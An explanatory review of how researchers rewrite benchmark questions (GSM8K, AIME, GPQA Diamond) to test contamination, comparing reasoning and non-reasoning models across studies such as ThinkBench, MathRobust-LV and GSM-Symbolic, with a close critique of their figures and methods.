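# Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models on original and rewritten benchmark questions

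## Why benchmark questions are rewritten

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. To find out how much a score depends on this exposure, researchers rewrite the questions and compare the same model's scores on both versions.

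In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. In a rewritten version, a farm might send three crates of apples to each of two shops twice a week, and the task would be to find how many crates it sends in a year. The calculation and answer are the same. If a model answers 624 for the letters but 312 for the crates, there are several possible explanations. Its training data may have included the letter problem and its answer, and the model may have no reliable method for problems of this kind. It may instead have a method that sometimes fails, and happened to fail on the crates. Or the new wording may be harder to follow. One pair of questions cannot show which explanation is correct, so the experiments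 use many pairs.

An *item* is one benchmark question with its reference answer, and a *variant* is a rewritten version of an item. The *gap* is a model's accuracy on the variants minus its accuracy on the originals. A model that scores 90% on the originals and 84% on the variants has a gap of −6 percentage points.

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model can be trained on an item without memorising it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines *memorisation* as the ability to reproduce an earlier sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) almost exactly, an ability that typically survives only small changes to the wording. If that is right, rewriting an item should expose memorisation.

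*Generalisation* is success on problems that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. The next question is new to both, but the first model may have to reason its way through it, while the second may complete it by something like muscle memory. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, whether the copies were exact or reworded. Accuracy did not change on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance there, so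 the comparison is weak. The researchers call such gains *shallow generalisation*. A model with these gains could do well on rewritten items and still be worse at the underlying skill than its score suggests.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

A *reasoning model* is a language model whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to do this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program rewarded those that reached the correct result in the required format, and nobody marked the steps in between. The training procedure then scored each attempt against the others in its group,

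$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})},$$

where r is the reward, and made the attempts with a high A more likely in future. Over the course of this training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew much longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and came to include checks and changes of approach. These figures belong to the experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero; the released DeepSeek-R1 went through further rounds of training to make its output readable and more useful outside mathematics.

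A non-reasoning model has not had this training and usually answers after little or no working. It can still write out steps if the prompt asks for them, which helps. This technique is known as chain-of-thought prompting. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote a full solution and 5.2% when it gave only the final number. So the two kinds of model differ in how much they write and in what their developers rewarded, and the line between them is not sharp. Many recent models also have a *thinking mode*, a setting that turns long reasoning on or off, or sets its length. The *MathArena* leaderboard, maintained by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), therefore lists entries such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "DeepSeek-V3.2 (Think)".

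Reasoning models are trained by practising on the kind of question that benchmarks contain, which gives test items another way into their training data. Non-reasoning models can be exposed in the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct, a non-reasoning model. (The Olmo team has since corrected the error.) A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation for either kind of model. Reasoning models could still plausibly cope better with rewritten questions, since a model that works out an answer has less need to recall it.

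### GSM8K, AIME and GPQA Diamond

Most of the comparisons use the same three benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It contains about 8,500 school word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Human writers composed the problems, and the team avoided ones that differ only in superficial details, the kind that later researchers added. The team estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

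The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. According to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), it has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This format makes marking easy to automate and lucky guesses rare. The exam is held twice a year with different questions, and model evaluations such as *AIME 2026* combine both exams into a set of 30, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

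GPQA tests graduate-level science. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending over half an hour per question with web access. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

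The best models now score near the maximum on all three. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) already reported top GSM8K scores above 95% in June 2024. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard was 98.13% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Vals AI has also retired its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%.

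### "In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution"

Papers on rewritten questions, such as *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), often call the original items *in-distribution* (ID) and the variants *out-of-distribution* (OOD). In machine learning, ID normally means that test data come from the same source as the training data, and OOD means that they come from a different one. Using the terms this way requires knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders don't know for most models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of what AI developers disclose, found that companies were most opaque about their training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

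Developers try to remove benchmark items from training data, but the usual filters look for matching strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of an open model's entire training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a benchmark, and states that this search will miss paraphrased or translated items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model with 13 billion parameters could match GPT-4's benchmark scores after training on reworded test items.

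Olmo 3's public training data allow a rare direct check of how often this happens by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all the data from later stages for *semantic duplicates*, meaning training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach the model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of problems from the programming site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than about 6.5% of these duplicates. They found no duplicates for MuSR, so the extent of the problem varies a good deal between benchmarks.

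A newly rewritten question can still resemble something the model saw in training, so the label out-of-distribution (OOD) is uncertain. The label in-distribution (ID) is just as uncertain, since an original question may never have been in the training data. In this literature, ID and OOD are best read as names for the two sets of questions, because researchers are assuming that the rewritten questions lie outside the training data.

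### Three kinds of comparison set

Researchers can compare the original questions with three other kinds. An *answer-preserving variant* changes the wording or the story but keeps the correct answer, as in the crates example. An *answer-changing variant* changes the numbers or conditions, which usually changes the answer. The third kind is a new question written in the style of the benchmark but not matched to any particular original.

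| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original item | James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. Pages in a year? | 624 |
| Answer-preserving variant | A farm sends 3 crates to each of 2 shops twice a week. Crates in a year? | 624 |
| Answer-changing variant | James writes a 5-page letter to each of 3 friends twice a week. Pages in a year? | 1,560 |
| Newly written question | Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in all. Selling price per share? | $44 |

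Researchers already have the reference answer for an answer-preserving variant, but the model may remember it too. If it connects the crates question with the original about letters, it can repeat 624 and be marked correct. Changing the numbers prevents this and lets researchers generate many variants of each question. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated 5,000 questions from 100 GSM8K items in *GSM-Symbolic*. However, researchers must then calculate every new answer correctly and make sure the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder.

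Both kinds of variant keep roughly the same solution path as the original. Balunovic and colleagues object that a model can therefore still benefit from having seen that path, and they prefer questions from competitions held after a model's release. To look for contamination, they compared scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. They found that most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. New competitions can still include problems similar to existing ones. In AIME 2025, 8 of the 30 problems were already online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. Without paired questions, the comparison also depends on whether the new set is as hard as the old one.

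### Where the method came from

The difficulty of making an equally hard test was plain from the start, in work on image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had tuned their programs for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They split the difference into three parts:

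$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. The left side is the gap defined above. L_S − L_D is the effect of adapting the program to the particular test items, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of the new images differing in kind or difficulty, and L_D′ − L_S′ is sampling error. These three terms correspond closely to the three explanations for the wrong answer about the crates.

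The ranking of the programs hardly changed on the new images, and the better programs tended to lose slightly less. If adaptation had caused the drop, the newest programs, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched to the old one. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

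Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, applied the idea to language models by turning problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into small computer programs. One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of SIXTEEN are not next to each other. The program substitutes other words with two E's and calculates the new answer, which is (n − 2)/n for a word of n letters. GPT-4 solved the original and one of three new versions. Across the benchmark, its accuracy was 25.98% on the originals, but only 10.82% when it had to solve the original and all three new versions of a problem. The team called the relative drop the *reasoning gap*. GPT-4's was 58.35%, the smallest of any model they tested, and the largest was 80.31%.

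Those figures look worse than they are. A model that answered each version correctly 80% of the time, with errors falling at random and no preference for the originals, would get all four right only 41% of the time, and its "reasoning gap" would be 49%. The team also expected chain-of-thought prompting to shrink the gaps, but did not use it.

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions instead, arguing that swapping numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. Their GSM1k has 1,205 problems, all written by people and matched to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and people working under a time limit solved about the same number of problems from each set. In tests between April and July 2024, some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than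 on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The strongest models at the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did little or no worse.

Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve problems of this difficulty whether or not it has also seen the test. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company seems unlikely to have kept the test items from its largest model alone.

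## Rewriting a question without changing its answer

Huang and colleagues released ThinkBench in February 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It was an early attempt to test reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same paired questions. The idea came from OpenAI's results for o1, one of the first reasoning models, which had solved 74% of AIME questions from 1983 to 2023 but only 50% of those from 2024. The median human score was about the same in both periods (4.81 and 5.0 out of 15), so the newer exam did not seem harder. Huang and colleagues suspected that o1 had been trained on many of the older questions.

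The researchers rewrote 500 AIME questions from 1983 to 2023, a set they call AIME-500, and all the questions in AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Each question has four variants with the same answer, one with a new scenario and three with added noise, for a total of 2,912. The researchers call these variants *semi-facts*, a term from the study of causal reasoning for a change that does not alter the outcome.

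### How ThinkBench makes its variants

Language models do the rewriting and most of the checking. Huang and colleagues give each model instructions for one job and call it an *agent*. A new scenario comes about in four steps:

1. One agent proposes a new setting for the question, and a verifier agent decides whether the core of the problem can carry over to it.
2. Another agent rewrites the question part by part, usually a sentence at a time, and uses the parts it has already rewritten as a reference.
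3. A second verifier checks that each new part has the same meaning as the old one, agrees with the earlier parts and fits the setting.
4. A third verifier compares the finished question with the original and checks that no information has gone missing.

Whenever a verifier rejects something, the agents generate it again.

One of the AIME questions asks for the product xy, where x and y are real numbers greater than 1 and

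$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10.$$

Bringing the exponents out in front gives x log_x y = 10 and 4y log_y x = 10. Since log_x y and log_y x multiply to 1, multiplying the two equations gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. In the variant, x and y are the growth rates of two species of plants, and the task is to find their product. The equation and the answer are the same. The plants add nothing to the problem, since growth rates have no reason to satisfy such an equation. A model that had memorised the original could probably still recognise the problem in this form.

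GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, solved the original but not the variant about plants. It began the variant correctly, with y = x^(10/x) and x^(4y) = y^10. Together these give 4y = 100/x, which is one step from the answer, but GPT-4o eliminated y instead and was left with x^(1 + 10/x) = 25, which has no neat solution. It guessed x = 5, although that makes the left side 125, then calculated xy = 125 but answered 400. These mistakes were in the algebra and had nothing to do with plants. Huang and colleagues ran every model once, at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which models choose their words partly at random, so on a second attempt GPT-4o might have solved the variant or failed the original.

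For multiple-choice questions, the agents also reword some options and shuffle their order. One question in a supplementary test on MMLU, a broad benchmark of academic knowledge, is which moral theory the philosopher Peter Carruthers applies to animals. The answer, contractualism, is option D in the original and option B in the variant. GPT-4o chose D both times, although D in the variant was Kantianism. It could have remembered the letter, but it could also have confused the two theories, and its explanation did mix them up.

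The three noise variants keep the original scenario and use methods from earlier robustness research. TextBugger adds typos, turning "There" into "Ix" in the published example. CheckList adds a random string such as "5XeflW1ZJc" to the end of the question. StressTest adds an irrelevant statement such as "true is true". The researchers applied each method only once per question to keep the amount of noise realistic, and a verifier agent checked that the result was still understandable. Additions like these are easy to recognise as irrelevant, and a more plausible distractor can do more harm. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a red herring in graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the model reasoned by default.

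Huang and colleagues also had three undergraduates who were good at mathematics check all the variants of the 30 AIME 2024 items. The students looked for changes in numbers, operations or conditions and found that the original answer still held in every case. They did not assess whether the variants were harder, and they did not check AIME-500 or GPQA Diamond.

The GPQA variants needed more checking because the agents added more to them. Average question length rose by about a quarter on GPQA Diamond, compared with a fifth on AIME-500. One chemistry question asks what forms when cyclohexanone reacts with several substances in turn, the last of which is diethylaminosulfur trifluoride. The variant adds background information and describes this substance as known for "sulfur-based modifications", but chemists use it to add fluorine. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the original correctly and the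 variant incorrectly. The false hint was not obviously the cause, because the model correctly identified the substance as a source of fluorine and went wrong elsewhere.

### The formula

ThinkBench combines a model's scores on the four kinds of variant into one figure:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\text{Acc}_{\text{scenario}} + \min\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{typos}},\ \text{Acc}_{\text{string}},\ \text{Acc}_{\text{sentence}}\big)\Big)$$

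OOD accuracy is the average of the score with new scenarios and the lowest of the three noise scores. On AIME-500, o1-preview scored 63.8% with new scenarios and 68.0% on its worst noise variant, so its OOD accuracy was 65.9%. It scored 74.2% on the original questions, which makes the relative gap (65.9 − 74.2)/74.2, or −11.2%. Because the formula uses the lowest of three noise scores, it can produce a small gap by chance even for a model that noise does not affect.

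### Results for reasoning and non-reasoning models

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025. Five were reasoning models: o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters trained on relatively little data. The table gives the results for four of the reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each cell contains the accuracy on the original questions, the OOD accuracy and the relative gap.

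| Model | AIME-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 74.2 → 65.9 (−11.2%) | 50.0 → 48.4 (−3.3%) | 68.4 → 63.8 (−6.8%) |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 92.2 → 83.4 (−9.5%) | 76.7 → 71.7 (−6.5%) | 72.7 → 71.0 (−2.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.0 → 82.8 (−10.0%) | 80.0 → 75.0 (−6.3%) | 74.7 → 68.2 (−8.7%) |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 75.2 → 57.4 (−23.7%) | 53.3 → 51.7 (−3.0%) | 52.5 → 50.8 (−3.3%) |
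| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 27.8 → 19.7 (−29.1%) | 13.3 → 10.0 (−24.8%) | 49.5 → 44.7 (−9.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (non-reasoning) | 52.8 → 42.9 (−18.8%) | 36.7 → 33.3 (−9.3%) | 58.1 → 53.0 (−8.8%) |

All six models did worse on the variants of all three benchmarks. The reasoning models mostly had smaller relative gaps, especially in mathematics. Across all 16 models, the average relative gap on AIME-500 was about −13% for the five reasoning models and −30% for the other eleven. On GPQA Diamond, the averages were about −5% and −7%.

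DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a useful pair to compare because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Their relative gaps were almost identical on GPQA Diamond, at −8.7% and −8.8%, but differed on AIME-500, at −10.0% and −18.8%. The AIME-500 difference comes mostly from V3's lower starting score, since the two models lost similar numbers of percentage points (9.2 and 9.9). In relative terms, reasoning training seems to have made R1 more robust in mathematics but not in science.

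The AIME 2024 figures are based on very few questions. GPT-4o's gap of −24.8% means it solved three questions instead of four. The figure for s1.1-32B is also doubtful. In a separate breakdown, Huang and colleagues report that it scored 50.0% with new scenarios and 47.8% with noise. Those scores would make its OOD accuracy 48.9% and its relative gap about −8%, not −3%.

### New scenarios and noise had different effects

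The same breakdown gives separate scores for new scenarios and noise on AIME-500. Ten of the 16 models solved at least a quarter of the originals:

| Model | Originals (%) | New scenario (%) | Worst noise variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 74.2 | 63.8 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 86.4 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 92.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.0 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
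| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 75.2 | 65.4 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.2 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 53.6 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.4 | 24.4 | 39.2 |

The reasoning models lost between 7 and 11 percentage points when the questions were given new scenarios. The two Qwen models and Llama lost between 14 and 18, even though they started with much lower scores. This is the best evidence in ThinkBench that rewriting lowers reasoning models' scores less. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lost about as many points as the reasoning models, though a larger share of their original scores.

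Noise produced nearly the opposite result. Qwen and Llama lost only 3 to 4 points, while the reasoning models lost between 6 and 26. s1.1-32B was the most extreme case, losing 10 points with new scenarios and 26 with noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on little data may have made it less robust. Averaging the two scores hides this contrast, and the choice to give noise half the weight considerably affects a model's overall gap.

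### Huang and colleagues' conclusions

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust. They note that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 kept high accuracy on the variants, and they take the larger gaps of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as a sign that these models rely more on memorisation. In the paper, they claim only that reasoning models show "relatively strong robustness" and most language models do not. The results support this for new scenarios in mathematics. They are much less clear for noise and for science questions, where Llama's relative gap of −1.3% was smaller than that of any reasoning model.

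They also conclude that AIME questions from before 2024 had leaked into training data. The average relative gap was −24.9% on AIME-500 but only −11.8% on AIME 2024, which was too recent for some of the models to have trained on. Very weak models inflate both averages. Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, solved 1.2% of the AIME-500 originals and 0.6% of the variants, which is a gap of −50%. But the five reasoning models alone show the same pattern, averaging about −13% on AIME-500 and −3% on AIME 2024.

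Leakage could plausibly explain this difference, but it would not easily explain the effect of noise. A question with a random string at the end keeps all its original wording, so a model that had memorised the answer should usually still recall it. Yet noise lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME-500 by 8 points and DeepSeek-V3's by nearly 11, so at least part of the gap on the older questions probably has another cause.

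Huang and colleagues also tested whether more computation when answering would help a non-reasoning model. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question 256 times and took the most common answer, which gave 52.4% accuracy on AIME-500 and 46.4% on the variants. They then used *process reward models*, separate models that score the steps of a solution, to pick the best of the 256 attempts. The most successful of these raised accuracy to 58.2% on the originals and 50.0% on the variants. With all four reward models, accuracy was still between 5 and 8 points lower on the variants than on the originals, so choosing among many attempts improved the scores without making the model noticeably more robust.

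### MathRobust-LV

ThinkBench mixes changes of story with typos and irrelevant text, whereas *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) changes only the wording of mathematics problems. The researchers had in mind teachers, who often reword a problem so that students cannot copy from one another. The numbers, method and answer stay the same, so the researchers expected a model that understands the mathematics to score as well on the reworded problems as on the originals.

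They first tried four kinds of change on a single problem: a new letter for the unknown, a new story, a complete rewrite with the same letter, and a complete rewrite with a new letter. Sixteen models attempted each version, and the results are averages of five runs. The complete rewrite with a new letter lowered scores the most, from 100% to 0% for o1-mini and from 100% to 20% for GPT-4o, and they chose it for the full test.

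But the rewritten problem in this trial has a flaw. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and they earn money for each dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x new dogs or if she took over x of Nate's. This gives

$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x},$$

and x = 5. In the rewrite, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio is between her first editions and his signed copies. If Bob gives Alice y signed copies, she has no more first editions than before. The right-hand side should therefore be 16/(12 − y), which makes the answer 8. The reference answer is still 5. Some of the models that failed this version may have failed because they followed its wording correctly.

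The full test starts from 130 problems, each with an unknown such as x and a real-world setting. Half come from the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. The other half come from past competitions on the website Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), and the researchers made sure none of these were also in MATH. Following four worked examples, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two variants of every problem, for a total of 520 variants. The researchers then checked the variants by hand and corrected them where necessary.

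Kirtane and colleagues tested 34 models. They report the share of questions each model solved on the first attempt. The trial used five runs, but they do not state how many times they ran the full test. The table gives each model's gap in percentage points.

| Models | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | GPT-5 −0.8; Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.2; Gemini 2.5 Flash −3.5; Claude Sonnet −3.3; Claude Opus −3.3 |
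| Qwen3 | 0.6B +3.2; 1.7B −2.2; 4B −5.2; 4B-Thinking −2.8; 8B +1.8; 14B −1.7; 30B −1.1; 30B-Thinking −5.1; 32B −4.4 |
| QwQ | 32B −2.1; 32B-Preview −0.7 |
| Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Qwen 1.5B −9.6; Qwen 7B −6.0; Qwen 32B −1.1; Llama 8B −0.3; Llama 70B −1.5; Qwen3 8B (May 2025 version) −0.9 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | Phi-4 +0.3; Reasoning −3.1; Reasoning-plus −2.3; Mini-instruct +1.9; Mini-reasoning −6.1 |
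| Nvidia | OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B −11.5; OpenMath-Nemotron 7B −0.9; Llama-Nemotron-Nano 4B −3.9; Llama-Nemotron-Nano 8B −6.1; AceMath-RL 7B −2.1 |
| Others | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct +2.8; DeepScaleR 1.5B −3.4 |

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models, and the average change across all 34 was a drop of 2.5 points. The individual errors often look like ordinary slips. One problem is about a lottery ticket with six different numbers from 1 to 46 whose product is a power of ten. Qwen3-4B identified the right pool of possible numbers in both versions. It then correctly counted four valid tickets in the original but found only two in the variant.

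### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that most models lose some accuracy when questions are reworded without changing the answer. In both, some of the strongest models were also among the most stable. On MathRobust-LV, GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 96.1% to 96.4%. The biggest losses were in small models, and in MathRobust-LV these included models trained to reason, so reasoning training does not make a model robust by itself. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 58.4% to 48.9%.

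MathRobust-LV gives less support to the claim that reasoning models are more robust than non-reasoning ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 48.3% on the original problems and 48.6% on the variants, while its reasoning version fell from 81.5% to 78.5%. Phi-4's overall score barely changed because it lost 3.6 points on the MATH problems but gained 4.2 on the AoPS problems, where it had solved only 17% of the originals. On the MATH problems, the reasoning version lost 3.8 points, almost the same as Phi-4.

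Kirtane and colleagues write that the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 generally lose more points than their counterparts when questions are rewritten. This is true of the 30B models, where the Thinking version lost 5.1 points and the ordinary one 1.1, but not of the 4B models, where the Thinking version lost 2.8 and the ordinary one 5.2. The ordinary Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, so this is not quite a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The test limited answers from open models to about 14,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest answers. That could explain why the 4B-Thinking model did worse than the ordinary 4B model on the original questions.

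The two halves of MathRobust-LV also allow a rough test of the leakage explanation. MATH has been a standard benchmark since 2021, so models are more likely to have trained on its problems than on the AoPS ones. If memorisation caused most of the gap, the gap should be larger on the MATH problems, as it was on the older AIME questions in ThinkBench. But the 34 models lost an average of about 1.4 points on the MATH problems and 3.5 on the AoPS problems. This is only weak evidence against leakage, because the AoPS problems are also online and are much harder for most of the models. A model that solves a problem only some of the time is more likely to get one version right and the other wrong. Still, the result means that a larger gap on one set of questions can have causes other than memorisation.

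### How much the wording has to change

Light rewording of easy questions hardly changes models' scores. *TEMPER* (2026) is mainly about emotional language in questions, but it includes a control test with neutral paraphrases of GSM8K and two other school-level benchmarks. Across 18 models, scores on the originals and paraphrases differed by 1.4 points on average, or 1.3 when the models wrote out their steps. Some models did slightly better on the paraphrases and others slightly worse.

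*EngTrace* (2025) used stricter checks on university-style engineering problems. Of 450 paraphrases, 314 passed an automatic check, and experts kept 275 of these. Eleven models' rankings on the paraphrases and on the originals had a Kendall's τ of 0.72, where 1 means two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Rankings from two separate samples of original questions typically had a τ of about 0.81, and often 0.75 or less, so the paraphrases changed the ranking little more than a fresh sample of questions would have. The researchers add that paraphrasing can reveal memorised wording but not memorised methods.

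Larger changes in wording can still lower the accuracy of newer models. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used logic problems about the order of objects, such as which is in front of or behind another. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, and 11.2 points for GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-5 was no more robust than GPT-4.1 on this test, although it had lost almost no accuracy on the reworded mathematics problems in MathRobust-LV.

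A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when its answers to individual questions change. When the same researchers added distractors to the logic problems, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. *FormInv* (2026) found a similar inconsistency with equivalent statements of mathematical theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of the questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of only half of the theorems. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, answered 96.4% correctly and was consistent on 82% of the theorems.

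## Rewriting a question so that its answer changes

In an answer-changing variant, a remembered answer is wrong. A model that still answers 624 when James writes five-page letters to three friends is probably recalling the original problem. Most researchers use a program to calculate the new reference answers.

### Turning a question into a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released GSM-Symbolic in October 2024 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They picked 100 items at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers in the question and its solution with variables. As a template, the letter problem might read "[name] writes a [p]-page letter to [f] friends [t] times a week", with the answer 52 × p × f × t.

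The person writing the template also lists the values each variable can take and any conditions the values must meet together. The most common condition is divisibility. If the problem also asked how many 20-page notebooks James fills in a year, the number of pages would have to be a multiple of 20 for the answer to be a whole number. A program then draws values at random, discards combinations that break a condition, fills in the text and works out the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the ranges close to the numbers in GSM8K, but had to widen them slightly to get enough variants.

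They drew 50 variants from each template and arranged them as 50 tests of 100 questions, with one variant of every item in each test. A mistake in a template can spoil all 50 of its variants, so they made several checks:

- A program confirmed that none of the original names and numbers were left in the template, that the original values met the conditions, and that these values gave the original answer.
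- Reviewers read ten random variants of each template.
- After testing the models, reviewers went back to every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

### Results on GSM-Symbolic

The researchers tested 25 models. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the accuracy (%) of nine models on the 100 original items, on the variants, and on two sets of longer questions.

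| Model | Originals | Variants | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 |
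| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 |

Changing the names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's score. Of the two reasoning models, o1-mini gained 1.5 points and o1-preview lost 3.3, so these results don't suggest that reasoning models handle the changes better than a strong non-reasoning model. Most of the small models lost between 6 and 12 points, although other researchers dispute that many of these drops are statistically significant. The published results also seem to contain a copying error, because the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B have the same score on the variants, 74.6%, even though the base version solved 13 fewer of the 100 original questions.

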